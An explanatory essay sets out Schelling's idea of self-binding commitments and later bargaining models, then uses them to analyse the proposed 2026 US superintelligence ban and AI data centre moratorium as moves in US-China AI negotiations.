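# Self-binding commitments as a source of bargaining power in AI negotiations

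## What did Schelling mean by the power to bind oneself?

A self-binding commitment is a visible step that prevents a party from changing course later, or penalizes it for doing so, so that others expect it to follow through. Negotiators use such commitments to get better terms. The American economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of the idea in 1956.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent US ban on superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). No treaty obliges China to do the same, and people disagree about whether a domestic ban would help secure one. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI development that keeps it permanently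 in second place, so the United States must be ready to use a threat he calls throttling to encourage a mutual deal. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that the United States could regulate on its own, would probably keep its lead, and might not need an agreement.

As a graduate student, Schelling read reviews of the founding book of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, but not the book itself. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea of commitment struck him then. He next spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations for the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to post-war Europe, where he continually saw the idea at work. He published it in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) and reprinted the essay as a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The game theorist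 Roger Myerson credits that book with turning his field towards the problem of how people commit themselves to threats and promises, which the main approach of the 1950s had assumed away. Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009) gives a detailed account.

### A range with no resting place

Schelling wanted to explain the part of bargaining where more for one party means less for the other, such as setting the price of a business with a single interested buyer, or deciding which of two dynamite trucks backs up when they meet on a road wide enough for one. He set aside the part where the parties look for an arrangement that benefits both.

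In such cases there is usually a range of outcomes that both sides prefer to no deal. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to the buyer and the owner would sell it for as little as $16,000. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, but the two valuations do not determine which price they will agree on. Each would give ground rather than lose the sale, and each knows this about the other. If the owner holds out for $19,000, the buyer can reason that he would really take $17,000, and the owner can reason the same way about the buyer. A party concedes only because he thinks the other will not, and the other holds firm only because he thinks the first will concede.

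Schelling looked for the source of bargaining power in tactics, particularly those that involve a voluntary and irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice. His paradox was that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The qualities that people usually call bargaining strength, such as intelligence, money or military power, do not always help, and sometimes they hurt. For example, a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A government too weak to collect its own taxes may receive aid that a competent one would not.

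### The house sale

Schelling's answer was that the buyer could convince the owner he will not go above $16,000 by making the claim true. A lie about his income would be hard to prove, and the owner may not believe him if he only says that he is firmly resolved. If the buyer wants the house because it is near his business, he could move the business, and then the house really would be worth only $16,000 to him. But he would gain nothing by moving, since he would be paying $16,000 for a house now worth $16,000 to him.

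The buyer does better by making an enforceable and irrevocable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. The table shows his gain at each price, using Schelling's numbers. Schelling gives no lowest price for the seller, but a minimum of $16,000 or slightly less fits his conclusion that the bet narrows the range to the point most favourable to the buyer.

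| Price | Buyer's gain without the bet | Buyer's gain with the bet |
|---|---|---|
| $16,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| $17,000 | $3,000 | −$2,000 |
| $18,000 | $2,000 | −$3,000 |
| $19,000 | $1,000 | −$4,000 |
| $20,000 | $0 | −$5,000 |
| No sale | $0 | $0 |

Before the bet, the seller could hold out for $19,000, reasonably hoping that the buyer would rather gain $1,000 than nothing. After the bet, the buyer would lose $4,000 by paying $19,000, so he does better to walk away. The seller can see this and must now choose between $16,000 and no sale. Unless he refuses out of spite, he takes the $16,000, and the buyer never pays the forfeit.

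The forfeit has to be larger than the most the buyer could gain by breaking his word, which here is just under $4,000. With a forfeit of $3,000, he would be no worse off paying $17,000 than with no sale, so the seller could push him up to that price. Schelling made the general point in the 1960 book that too small a penalty changes nobody's expectations, so a sensible player would not take it on.

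Much of the AI debate discussed below depends on what a negotiator commits to. In this example, the buyer binds himself to a demand by giving up the freedom to pay more, which only the seller was likely to profit from. Suppose instead that he forfeits $5,000 if he buys the house for *less* than $19,000. This commitment is just as visible and irreversible, and it removes just as much choice, but the price now lands somewhere between $19,000 and $20,000, and the seller gets the extra money.

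Schelling had the first kind of buyer in mind. He borrowed the phrase "last clear chance" from accident law to describe the position in which a commitment leaves the other party. The committed side gives up the initiative, "having rigged the incentives so that the other party must choose in one's favor". Giving up the initiative without rigging the incentives is only a loss. A state that forbids itself to build superintelligence has given up some freedom of choice, but the essay's paradox does not settle whether it has thereby pressed a demand on its rival or made a concession (something of value to the other side that a party gives up in bargaining, whether or not it receives anything in return).

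### What the tactic requires

Schelling admitted that the house sale is artificial, and he thought the interesting questions were whether and how anyone can make a commitment in practice. His discussion yields four requirements.

- The step must be irreversible, or at least cost more to undo than undoing it would bring in. A driver who speeds up until he cannot stop has met this requirement completely. The buyer with his bet has met it up to $5,000.
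- The other side must see the step and understand it. Otherwise, Schelling wrote, the device is "a needless surrender of flexibility". Talk alone seldom suffices, because the other side needs evidence: as Schelling put it in 1960, a person can post a signed cheque but cannot show over the telephone that it bears a real signature.
- It must come first. If the seller has already tied himself to $19,000, the buyer's bet only destroys the sale. Where both can commit, the power to do so amounts to the advantage of moving first.
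- Nobody who could release the committed party may have a reason to do so.

The bet is a weak commitment because the other bettor can release the buyer from it. That man collects $5,000 only if the buyer pays more than $16,000. If the seller tells him the house is about to sell at $16,000, he expects to collect nothing, so he will accept a modest sum to cancel the bet. The buyer and seller can then negotiate over the whole range from $16,000 to $20,000 again. Schelling thought most contractual commitments have this defect, because they move the negotiation to new people without ending it. He suggested that the third party could be someone expensive to reach, or that the buyer could bet with so many people that bringing them all in would cost too much. One could also imagine firms that hold such contracts for a living and whose success depends on a reputation for never renegotiating.

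Real negotiators can rarely use a bet to bind themselves, and Schelling listed the methods they use instead. One is to send an agent with narrow instructions. If a company's board authorises its buyer to pay up to $16,000, and the directors cannot meet again for several months, the buyer cannot offer more. Another is to hand the negotiation to someone with different incentives. A motorist settling out of court cannot threaten to sue as convincingly as his insurance company can, because the company has a reputation to protect in later cases. By 1960 Schelling was applying this idea to alliances. He interpreted the American defence agreement with Nationalist China partly as a way to pass the decision to fight to a government whose resolve nobody would doubt.

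Public pledges can also bind a negotiator. Before a wage negotiation, union officials who want $2 and expect an offer of $1.60 may persuade their members that the firm can pay $2 and that only incompetent negotiators would settle for much less. They then confront management with a strike that, by their own doing, they can no longer prevent. National representatives do the same when they make statements at home that rouse public opinion against any concession. Such a pledge works only if both the opening demand and the final settlement are public, because otherwise no audience can punish a retreat. It is also stronger when it rests on a principle. A negotiator committed to $2.07½ an hour can be asked why not $2.02¼, whereas one committed to "cost-of-living increases" has a reason to refuse less.

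The legislature example is the most useful for relations between states. When the US government negotiates with other governments over tariffs or the uses of foreign aid, an executive that is free to strike the best bargain it can may end up giving way, because its partners believe it would rather concede than break off the talks. Its position is stronger if a law fixes the terms and Congress clearly will not reconvene in time to change it. Both conditions are necessary, because a law that Congress could amend next week would do little to convince the other side that the terms are fixed. As in the house sale, the law stops the American negotiator from giving the other side more.

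A government that wants to bind itself faces a problem the house buyer didn't, because his bet assumed a court would enforce it. Myerson observes that relying on the state for enforcement leaves open what holds the state's own officials to their word. Drawing on Schelling, he answers that a party can stake its relationship with others, so that they would treat it worse if it broke its word.

### Threats and promises

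The buyer's bet is an unconditional commitment to pay $16,000 and no more, whatever the seller does. Threats and promises are conditional commitments, which bind a person to a rule for responding to the other side. Schelling wrote in 1960 that an ordinary commitment fixes a course of action, while a threat fixes a course of *reaction*.

A union that says it will call a long strike unless the firm adds a few cents to the wage is making a threat. The strike would cost its members more than the raise is worth, so if the firm refuses, the union would rather not strike. Schelling defines a threat as a declaration that one will do something one would prefer not to do when the time comes. (If the speaker would want to do it anyway, he is only giving a warning.) A threat therefore needs binding, just as the buyer's demand did. In one of the 1960 examples, there are two players, Row and Column. Left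 alone, Column picks the option that gives it 2 and Row 1. Row declares that if Column does so, it will respond in a way that leaves both with 0. If Column believes this, it switches to its other option and takes 1. If it doesn't, it goes ahead, and Row will back down and accept 1 unless something binds it to carry out the threat. As long as Column is certain that Row would carry out the threat, it doesn't matter how much more Row would suffer than Column.

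A promise binds its maker for the other party's benefit, unlike the house buyer's bet. Schelling started from the odd fact that a corporation's legal privileges include the right to be sued. Nobody wants to be sued, but a firm that nobody could sue could not borrow money, because no lender would trust its promise to repay. The party who benefits from a promise can release its maker, as when a lender forgives a debt, but the house buyer's bet would be useless if the seller could cancel it.

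Schelling saw that one side can sometimes gain by promising to give up an option, even if the other side promises nothing. In another of his 1960 games, Column would like to cooperate but would lose 1 if Row took advantage, so it doesn't cooperate and both get 0. If Row visibly promises not to take advantage, Column cooperates and both get 1. Row's promise is enough because Column has no wish to cheat once reassured. Schelling compared this with a game in which Column would gain by cheating a trusting Row. There, a promise from Row alone achieves nothing, and both must promise.

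Schelling's example from world affairs is the closest thing in the two works to an AI ban. He wrote that a nation known to be on the verge of a decisive surprise-attack weapon may have reason to forswear it unilaterally, if it can find any way to do so, because otherwise a desperate enemy might strike first while it still can. The nation gains by avoiding that attack. Schelling did not claim that the enemy would give up its own weapon in return.

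Many situations call for both a threat and a promise. In a game at the end of the 1956 essay, one player can get what he wants only by committing himself both to hurt the other if the other defects and to refrain from exploiting him if he cooperates. The threat alone would not work, because the other player would do no better by giving in. A rule such as "we pause while you pause and resume if you race" also combines a promise with a threat.

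### How commitments go wrong

Schelling's first worry about commitment was that both parties might bind themselves to incompatible positions, so he did not present it as a reliable way to win. In a society where any offer sealed with the words "cross my heart" is absolutely final, whoever speaks first wins if the parties talk face to face. If they bargain by letter, each may sign a final offer before the other's arrives, and then there is no sale, although both wanted one. Similarly, in the simplest game in Schelling's essay, the first player to commit gets the better outcome, but if both commit at once, each gets zero. The danger is worse when messages travel slowly or commitments become firm gradually, and awareness of it can deter both sides from committing at all.

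A commitment can also demand too much. Suppose the seller in the house sale would accept nothing under $17,000. The buyer's bet then prevents a sale that would have been worth $3,000 to the two of them together, and he finds this out only after he has made the bet. A failed threat creates a similar problem. Once the other side has done what the threat was meant to deter, the threat has no deterrent value, and both parties would like to cancel it. But they disagree about how, because different ways of backing out have different outcomes for each of them, and a threatener who ignores his own word damages his reputation.

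Schelling thought that neither side can easily tell how strong a commitment is, not even the side that made it. An opponent may try to make the commitment ambiguous, for instance by showing that "productivity" has several meanings, until the audience at home can no longer tell whether a given settlement breaks the pledge. Sometimes the committed party welcomes the ambiguity because it wants to retreat without looking beaten. Any loophole that the other side can see weakens the commitment from the start.

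Schelling added that there is no simple, universal way for people or nations to commit themselves, and that the means are not equally open to everyone. He noted that a democratic government may differ from a totalitarian one in its ability to bind itself through public opinion.

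## When does a commitment win a better deal, and when does it cause deadlock?

Schelling showed by example how a commitment can win a better deal and how two commitments can cause deadlock. Economists have since built mathematical models of when each happens. Many of these models build on a game that John Nash published in 1953, in which two sides divide a fixed amount, say 100. Each side names a share without knowing the other's. If the shares add up to 100 or less, each side gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing.

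Economists look for the equilibria of such a game, which are pairs of choices where neither side could gain by changing only its own. Demands of 50 and 50 are an equilibrium, and so are demands of 90 and 10. Both sides demanding all 100 is also an equilibrium, because neither can then get anything by asking for less. So if demands bind perfectly, both deadlock and any division are possible in theory. In later models, negotiators can commit only imperfectly.

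### Costs that nobody knows in advance

Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, turned Schelling's account into a two-stage model. Both sides first announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each side then decides whether to stick to its demand or back down and incur a revocation cost. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, explains that neither side knows its revocation cost when it makes its demand, but each learns its own before deciding whether to back down. The cost doesn't depend on how far the side retreats.

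Crawford proved that disagreement can occur in this game. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) summarises the stronger result that every equilibrium includes some chance of disagreement when a high revocation cost is unlikely. Deadlock can arise even when commitments are probably weak, because a side whose revocation cost is probably low has little to lose by pressing a demand. Both sides reason this way, and occasionally both find that their revocation costs are too high to retreat.

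Crawford's model is less useful for working out how much each side gets. Tatur points out in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* that Crawford assumed a fixed division for the case where both sides back down. As commitments get weaker, the shares in Crawford's equilibria approach that assumed division.

### Why a higher cost of backing down brings a larger share

*A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996) studies how the cost of revoking a commitment affects each side's share. Both sides know each other's costs from the start, and the costs grow with the size of the retreat. If the demands clash, the model uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the division with the largest product of the two sides' gains. Under certain assumptions about the costs, Muthoo proved that there is only one equilibrium, in which a side gets a larger share the more each further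 unit of retreat would cost it. The chapter *Commitment Tactics* (1999) in his bargaining textbook calls such commitments partial because a negotiator can revoke them, but possibly at a cost.

Suppose that A and B divide 100, and that the penalty for each unit accepted below one's demand is 2 for A and 1 for B. If A demands 51 and B demands 50, one of them has to give up a unit. If A does, it ends up with 48 after the penalty and B gets 50, so the product is 2,400. If B does, it ends up with 48 after the penalty and A gets 51, so the product is 2,448. The second product is higher, so under the formula B gives way. The table shows the outcome for this and some other pairs of demands.

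| Demands (A, B) | Agreed shares (A, B) | What each has left after costs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| 51, 50 | 51, 49 | 51, 48 |
| 50, 51 | 50, 50 | 50, 49 |
| 60, 40 | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |
| 61, 40 | 60.33, 39.67 | 59, 39.33 |
| 60, 41 | 59.75, 40.25 | 59.25, 39.5 |

Starting from equal demands, A gains by asking for one more unit and B doesn't, so 50 and 50 is not an equilibrium. At 60 and 40, either side would lose by asking for more. When costs rise in a straight line like this, and k_A and k_B are what A and B pay for each unit they concede, the equilibrium is:

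A's share = 100 × (1 + k_A) / (2 + k_A + k_B)

With penalties of 2 for A and 1 for B on each unit conceded, A's share is 100 × 3/5 = 60. The shares are in the ratio 3 to 2 because A loses 3 for each unit it concedes (the unit itself and the penalty of 2), while B loses only 2. If A's penalty rose to 5, its share would rise to 75. If B's penalty then rose to 5 as well, they would split the 100 equally. Neither side incurs a penalty in equilibrium, because their demands add up to exactly 100.

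Muthoo's formula leaves out the haggling that would follow a clash. Dutta reports that Leventoğlu and Tarar (2005) model it by having the two sides make offers in turn, and that some value is then lost except in the limit where both sides are perfectly patient.

In his own version, Dutta gave each side only one more move after a clash, in which it could either stick to its position or accept the other side's offer. This version has a range of equilibria. With penalties of 2 and 1, A can get anything from 50 to 75. If both penalties are ten times as high, the range narrows to between 64.5 and 67.7, and as they rise further it converges on two thirds.

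Dutta's version also shows why A can't get 80. Suppose A demands 80 and B demands 41, which together exceed 100 by 21. If B backed down, it would get 20 and pay a penalty of 21, so it prefers no deal. If A backs down, it gets 59 and pays 42, which leaves it 17 ahead, so A gives way. B's commitment is believable because A's high demand leaves B no reason to retreat.

### Commitments that may fail

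In the models of Muthoo and Dutta, both sides know the costs and reach an agreement. Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen showed in 2008 that deadlock returns when attempts to commit may fail. According to Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, clashing demands may be unavoidable when negotiators can attempt commitments only before the talks, the commitments are irreversible and cost little to attempt, and the attempts may fail. According to Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, the only equilibrium is for both sides to try to claim the entire amount.

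A simplified example shows why. Suppose each attempt to commit works half the time. A side whose attempt fails gives way to a side whose attempt has worked, and if neither attempt has worked they split the 100 equally. If B tries to claim everything, A gets nothing whenever B's attempt works, whether or not A tries too. When B's attempt fails, A gets 100 if its own attempt has worked and 50 otherwise, so trying raises A's average from 25 to 37.5. If B doesn't try, trying raises A's average from 50 to 75.

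B is in the same position, so both try to commit. A quarter of the time both attempts work and there is no deal. Each side averages 37.5, although each would have had 50 if neither had tried.

In this example, more reliable commitments make things worse up to a point. If attempts to commit worked 90 percent of the time, both sides would still try as long as trying cost less than 4.5, and 81 percent of negotiations would fail. If attempts always worked, A would gain nothing by contesting B's claim, so it would stay out if trying had even a tiny cost. B would then take everything without deadlock.

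Tatur considers the opposite case, commitments that almost never bind. He starts with Greece's 2015 negotiations with its creditors. On May 15 Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras publicly confirmed his "red lines" on pensions and labour law. On July 13 he signed a preliminary agreement that broke almost all of them in return for an 86 billion euro rescue package. Tatur asks why a government would draw lines that most observers didn't expect it to keep. He presumes that Tsipras and his ministers hoped to shift the starting point of the later talks.

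In Tatur's model, each side names a price and tries to commit to it, and each attempt has a small chance of binding. The other side sees the attempt but not whether it worked. If neither commitment binds, the two sides can compromise between their prices. In equilibrium, both demand slightly too much and then nearly always settle. The less often commitments bind, the closer the deal comes to a version of the Nash bargaining solution in which the side with the more reliable commitments gets more.

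For two equally skilled negotiators who care only about the amount, the ratio of their shares therefore approaches the ratio of the probabilities that their commitments bind. If A's commitments bind 3 percent of the time and B's bind 1 percent of the time, A gets close to 75 of the 100. The talks fail only if both commitments bind, which happens about 3 times in 10,000.

The Greek case illustrates the question but is weak evidence for the answer, because nobody knows what deal Greece would have got without the red lines. Tatur also mentions a 2015 German wage round in which the union IG Metall asked for 5.5 percent, the employers offered 2.2 percent and they settled on 3.4 percent. This fits his model, but ordinary haggling would explain it just as well.

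### Commitments that last, and commitments that lapse

All the models so far give the parties one chance to commit. Dutta suggested in 2012 that repeating his game could represent international negotiations, where governments can change their public demands after a failed round but face a penalty for backing down within a round. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) analyzes this repeated game. If both sides stick to clashing demands, they announce new ones in the next period, and the delay leaves them worse off.

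He defines negotiators as knowing each other well if they never follow a plan when both would prefer another, and finds that such negotiators agree at once. As the cost of conceding rises, only one division remains possible for them, which depends on how patient each side is and how their concession costs compare. In other equilibria, the two sides start with extreme demands and soften them over time, which delays agreement.

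How long a commitment lasts also matters. Miettinen and Perea study commitments that expire after every round, as when delegates go home for new instructions. The proposer then has no use for a commitment, because it can wait to see what the responder has committed to and offer exactly that. The responder knows this and commits to demanding the most the proposer would be willing to give. They agree immediately, and the responder has the advantage that the proposer would have without commitments.

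*Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) studies commitments that last for an unpredictable time. Both sides begin with incompatible demands and wait until one side's commitment wears off. The faster commitments wear off, the more equal the final terms are.

### A first move that the other side sees imperfectly

Schelling argued that a commitment works only if the other side can see it. In 1995 the economist Kyle Bagwell asked what happens if the other side sees it almost perfectly. Suppose that A and B are dividing 100, and that A can first spend 2 on a campaign that rouses its public so much that A cannot accept less than 80. B then asks for either 20 or 50. If B can see the campaign, A runs it, B asks for 20, and A ends up with 78. If there is no campaign, B asks for 50 and each side gets half.

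Now suppose that B relies on a report that is right 99 percent of the time. If B is certain that A runs the campaign, it will treat a report of no campaign as a mistake and ask for 20 anyway. But then A could skip the campaign, save the 2 and still get 80, so B can't be certain. The only equilibrium in which neither side chooses at random is one where A doesn't run the campaign and B asks for 50, so a 1 percent chance of error removes the whole advantage of moving first.

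Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997 that the advantage survives if the parties may choose at random. This example has another equilibrium, in which A runs the campaign about 99.3 percent of the time. B always asks for 20 after a report of a campaign, and asks for 50 about 7 percent of the time after a report of no campaign. That is just enough to keep A from skipping the campaign regularly, and A averages 77.9, almost as much as with perfect observation. We can't tell from the mathematics alone which of the two equilibria people will play. Giovanni Maggi argued in 1999 that private information can also restore the value of moving first. If A knows something about its own situation that B doesn't, B has reason to take an unexpected report seriously, because it may reflect a real difference and not a mistake.

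Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller tested Bagwell's prediction in a laboratory experiment, published in 2000, that varied how reliable the second player's signal was. They found no support for the prediction among experienced players.

### Commitment in the laboratory

Chlaß and Miettinen found few bargaining experiments in which people know the payoffs and can bind themselves beforehand, so they ran their own with 288 students in Jena, Germany. Pairs divided 12 euros in an ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. Each student played 16 rounds in the same role, with a new partner each round.

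A third of the students played the plain ultimatum game. In the second group, the responder could first announce a binding minimum, which the proposer saw before making an offer. In the third group, both players could bind themselves at the same time. A purely self-interested responder in the second group should insist on 10 euros and leave the proposer with the 2 he would get anyway.

No responder did this. Their commitments averaged about 6.4 euros in the two groups that allowed them, and most were close to half. Proposers in the plain game were greedier. Seven of them proposed to keep 10 euros or more, 39 times between them. Commitments still helped the responders, who earned on average 1.24 euros more per round than responders in the plain game, and about 2.3 to 2.4 euros more by the last round.

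This gain came from fewer failed deals. By the last round, proposers earned about as much with commitments as without them. Late in the experiment, an agreement was about 21 percentage points more likely when only the responder could commit than in the plain game, and about 26 points more likely when both could. Nearly every pair then reached a deal. When both could commit, almost all of them ended up asking for 5 or 6 euros, although proposers had nothing to gain from committing.

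Chlaß and Miettinen think the students rewarded partners who left them a fair range of options, and they find that this explanation fits better than a simple dislike of unequal payoffs. The result is encouraging about deadlock, but deadlock was easy to avoid in this experiment because an equal split of 12 euros is obvious, and commitments always worked and could not be withdrawn. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the situations that Crawford and the 2008 model describe, in which neither side knows whose commitment will hold.

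Chlaß and Miettinen review two other experiments with broadly similar results. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) let players in an ultimatum game send a delegate whose incentives the other side could see, which helped whichever side sent one. Chen and colleagues (2024) let responders choose both a minimum acceptable offer and the penalty they would pay for accepting less. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was high enough to make the commitment credible, but many responders chose one too low to bind them. Responders also didn't adjust their commitments when they learned that the proposer had already made one, which can lead to deadlock in a real negotiation.

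### What this requires of a real negotiation

In the bargaining models, a commitment brings a larger share because the revocation cost applies when a party accepts less than it demanded. A law that would embarrass a government for signing a weak AI treaty puts it in A's position in Muthoo's example. A law that penalizes resuming AI development is different, because the government would want to resume if its rival refused to cooperate. The law then penalizes the government's best response to a refusal, and these models give no reason to think that this improves its terms.

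Each side must also have a fair idea of how much the other would lose by backing down, as the parties in Muthoo's model do. Schelling doubted that negotiators can easily judge this, and if he was right, governments are closer to the parties in Crawford's model. A government in that position runs some risk of deadlock whenever it takes a public stand, and the risk is greatest if the other side takes one at the same time and each stand has a good but uncertain chance of holding.

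The size of the demand also matters. The students in Jena who asked for about half rarely failed to get a deal, but a rival offered almost nothing has no reason to back down. If Salib is right that China would refuse to stay in second place for good, the United States would not benefit from binding itself more firmly to terms that keep China there.

An agreement on AI might need the consent of more than two states. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* models a negotiation in which each party can declare that it will reject any proposal that gives it less than some minimum, and the declaration binds with a given probability. If every party must agree, there is always an equilibrium that wastes some of the gains from agreement, and an efficient one exists only if there are few enough parties and their declarations are likely enough to bind. If a majority can decide, every equilibrium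 is efficient. States usually can't outvote each other on a treaty, so adding more states makes this waste harder to avoid.

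## What would the AI bans proposed in 2026 forbid, and what would end them?

The bet in Schelling's house sale helps the buyer only because of its terms. An AI ban's effect on a negotiation also depends on its terms, especially who could lift it and whether anything the rival does would change it.

In March 2026 Sanders introduced S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), in the US Senate. It would halt the construction of data centres for AI. In September he and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently forbid superintelligence and pause work on today's most advanced systems. The only clause in either bill known to depend on what other countries do is in S. 4214, and it governs American hardware exports, not American AI development.

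A bill in the United Kingdom also seeks a ban, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME on 8 September. The British government's *Artificial intelligence update*, published the day before, listed no bill on the most capable AI systems, so the ban does not appear to be government policy.

### What the superintelligence ban covers

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence during September. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September, their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI whose abilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. By the time Sanders introduced the bill on 23 September, the sponsors' press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar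 Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". The House bill has nearly the same wording, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

A system that equalled human specialists in forty fields out of a hundred and lagged behind them in the rest would probably fall under the first definition, because forty fields are a broad range. It would not fall under the later one, which requires a system to exceed specialists in most fields. The later wording lets companies build more capable systems before the ban applies.

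Both versions add a second test, based on danger rather than general ability. Under the September 23 wording, the ban also covers AI capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. A system could meet this test even if it were worse than people at most other things.

Neither test gives a number that an outsider could check. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities become unacceptable. Ambiguous wording weakens a commitment, as Schelling warned, and the US government itself could use this ambiguity to keep a system outside the ban.

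The bill would ban anyone from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The Standard reports that it would also restrict systems that could help create superintelligence. Casar said the bill would immediately halt other dangerous capabilities, such as developing biochemical weapons or replacing human researchers in developing new AI. The sponsors say AI models can already automate research to build smarter AI, so this last restriction could affect companies well before the ban on superintelligence does.

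People who recklessly break certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, a term the sponsors' summary compares to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Tom's Guide reports that they could lose their authorization to operate, and that the government could seize the intellectual property and other assets involved.

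These penalties fall on American companies and the people who run them, and the sponsors present the bill mainly as a way of controlling those companies. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quoted earlier pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and said that none had taken meaningful steps to honour them. Anthropic made its pledge in 2023, but Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company can drop such a pledge with few consequences, whereas a law with prison terms would threaten everyone under US jurisdiction with punishment for breaking it. The US government would face none of these penalties if it repealed the law.

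### Who could end the pause

The ban on superintelligence has no end date. Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that lifting it would take another act of Congress. The pause on advanced AI is temporary, and different events would end it.

The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's account of the House bill. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach the threshold in under twelve days. The secretary of the new department would adjust the threshold every year, so it could rise or fall without a vote in Congress, although Landes calls it a hard ceiling.

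During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune a system above the threshold, or deploy one they had not yet released. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually for a particular purpose. People could apparently keep using models already on the market. Read literally, the rule against modifying a model would also stop a company from retraining one of those models to fix a safety flaw, unless the bill makes an exception.

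The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. The US government controls both conditions. A president could end the pause sooner by filling the posts quickly and approving undemanding rules, or prolong it by leaving posts vacant. China could not change the length of the pause by racing or holding back.

Tom's Guide reports that after the pause ended, companies would need government authorization to develop or distribute advanced models, and approval before deploying them. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or disable it.

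The sponsors also want a worldwide ban. According to their summary, the bill would make it US policy to pursue international agreements, coordinate with allies, and use measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. The permanent ban on American companies would not depend on these efforts succeeding, and would still apply if China refused every proposal.

A trigger clause could tie the ban to China's conduct by starting, suspending or ending it when a stated event occurs. For instance, Congress could let the ban take effect only once China had adopted one, or suspend it if China was found to be building superintelligence. The sponsors' summaries and the press accounts describe no such clause, but a short summary may leave out this kind of detail. The absence of a trigger clause is therefore less certain here than in S. 4214, whose wording settles the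 matter.

### The data centre moratorium

From the day it became law, S. 4214 would forbid anyone to start or continue building an AI data centre, or to upgrade an existing one. Companies could still train and run models in the centres they already had.

A site counts as an AI data centre if it is used to develop or run AI models at scale, a phrase the bill leaves undefined. A site also counts, whatever its use, if it has a capacity or peak load of more than 20 megawatts and either liquid cooling for individual components or a design that can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. Some scientific supercomputers that have nothing to do with AI could therefore count.

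Section 3(b) sets out what would end the moratorium. Congress would first have to pass one or more laws that ensure all of the following:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release.
- Workers benefit from the economic gains of AI, including through policies to prevent job losses and to share the companies' wealth with the public.
- New data centres do not raise consumers' electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs, and go ahead only if the affected communities can approve or reject them.

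One of these laws would also have to state expressly that the moratorium is over. Without that statement, building could not resume even if Congress passed every safeguard on the list. No official or court could lift the moratorium by declaring the conditions met.

A later Congress that disliked the safeguards could end the moratorium with a one-line law. This would not be a valid ending under Section 3(b), but Congress can always repeal its own earlier statutes. In practice the moratorium would last until both chambers and the president agreed to end it, or until two thirds of each chamber overrode the president's veto.

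The moratorium would not depend on what China built in the meantime. The bill's findings, in which Congress states its reasons, quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries also slowed down. They also cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had paused too. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, repeats both statements. Amodei and Hassabis were describing a conditional commitment, "we pause while you pause", but Sanders used their words to support a moratorium without the condition.

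The findings also quote the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The letter asked for a pause that was public and verifiable and included all key actors. S. 4214 would come closer to being public and verifiable than to including all key actors. The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each AI data centre, including its energy use and infrastructure needs, and could issue subpoenas and carry out inspections to check compliance. Other governments could read the reports, but nothing would require them to publish their own.

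### The clause that depends on other countries

Section 4 of the U.S. Senate bill is a reciprocity clause. It would require the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit exports of computing hardware to any country without laws comparable to those described in section 3(b). The ban would cover chips and any product that contains them, such as computers and networking equipment, when the buyer would use them in an AI data centre or to train or deploy AI models at scale. It would also cover re-exports, where a buyer sends the hardware on to another country, and transfers between users within one foreign country.

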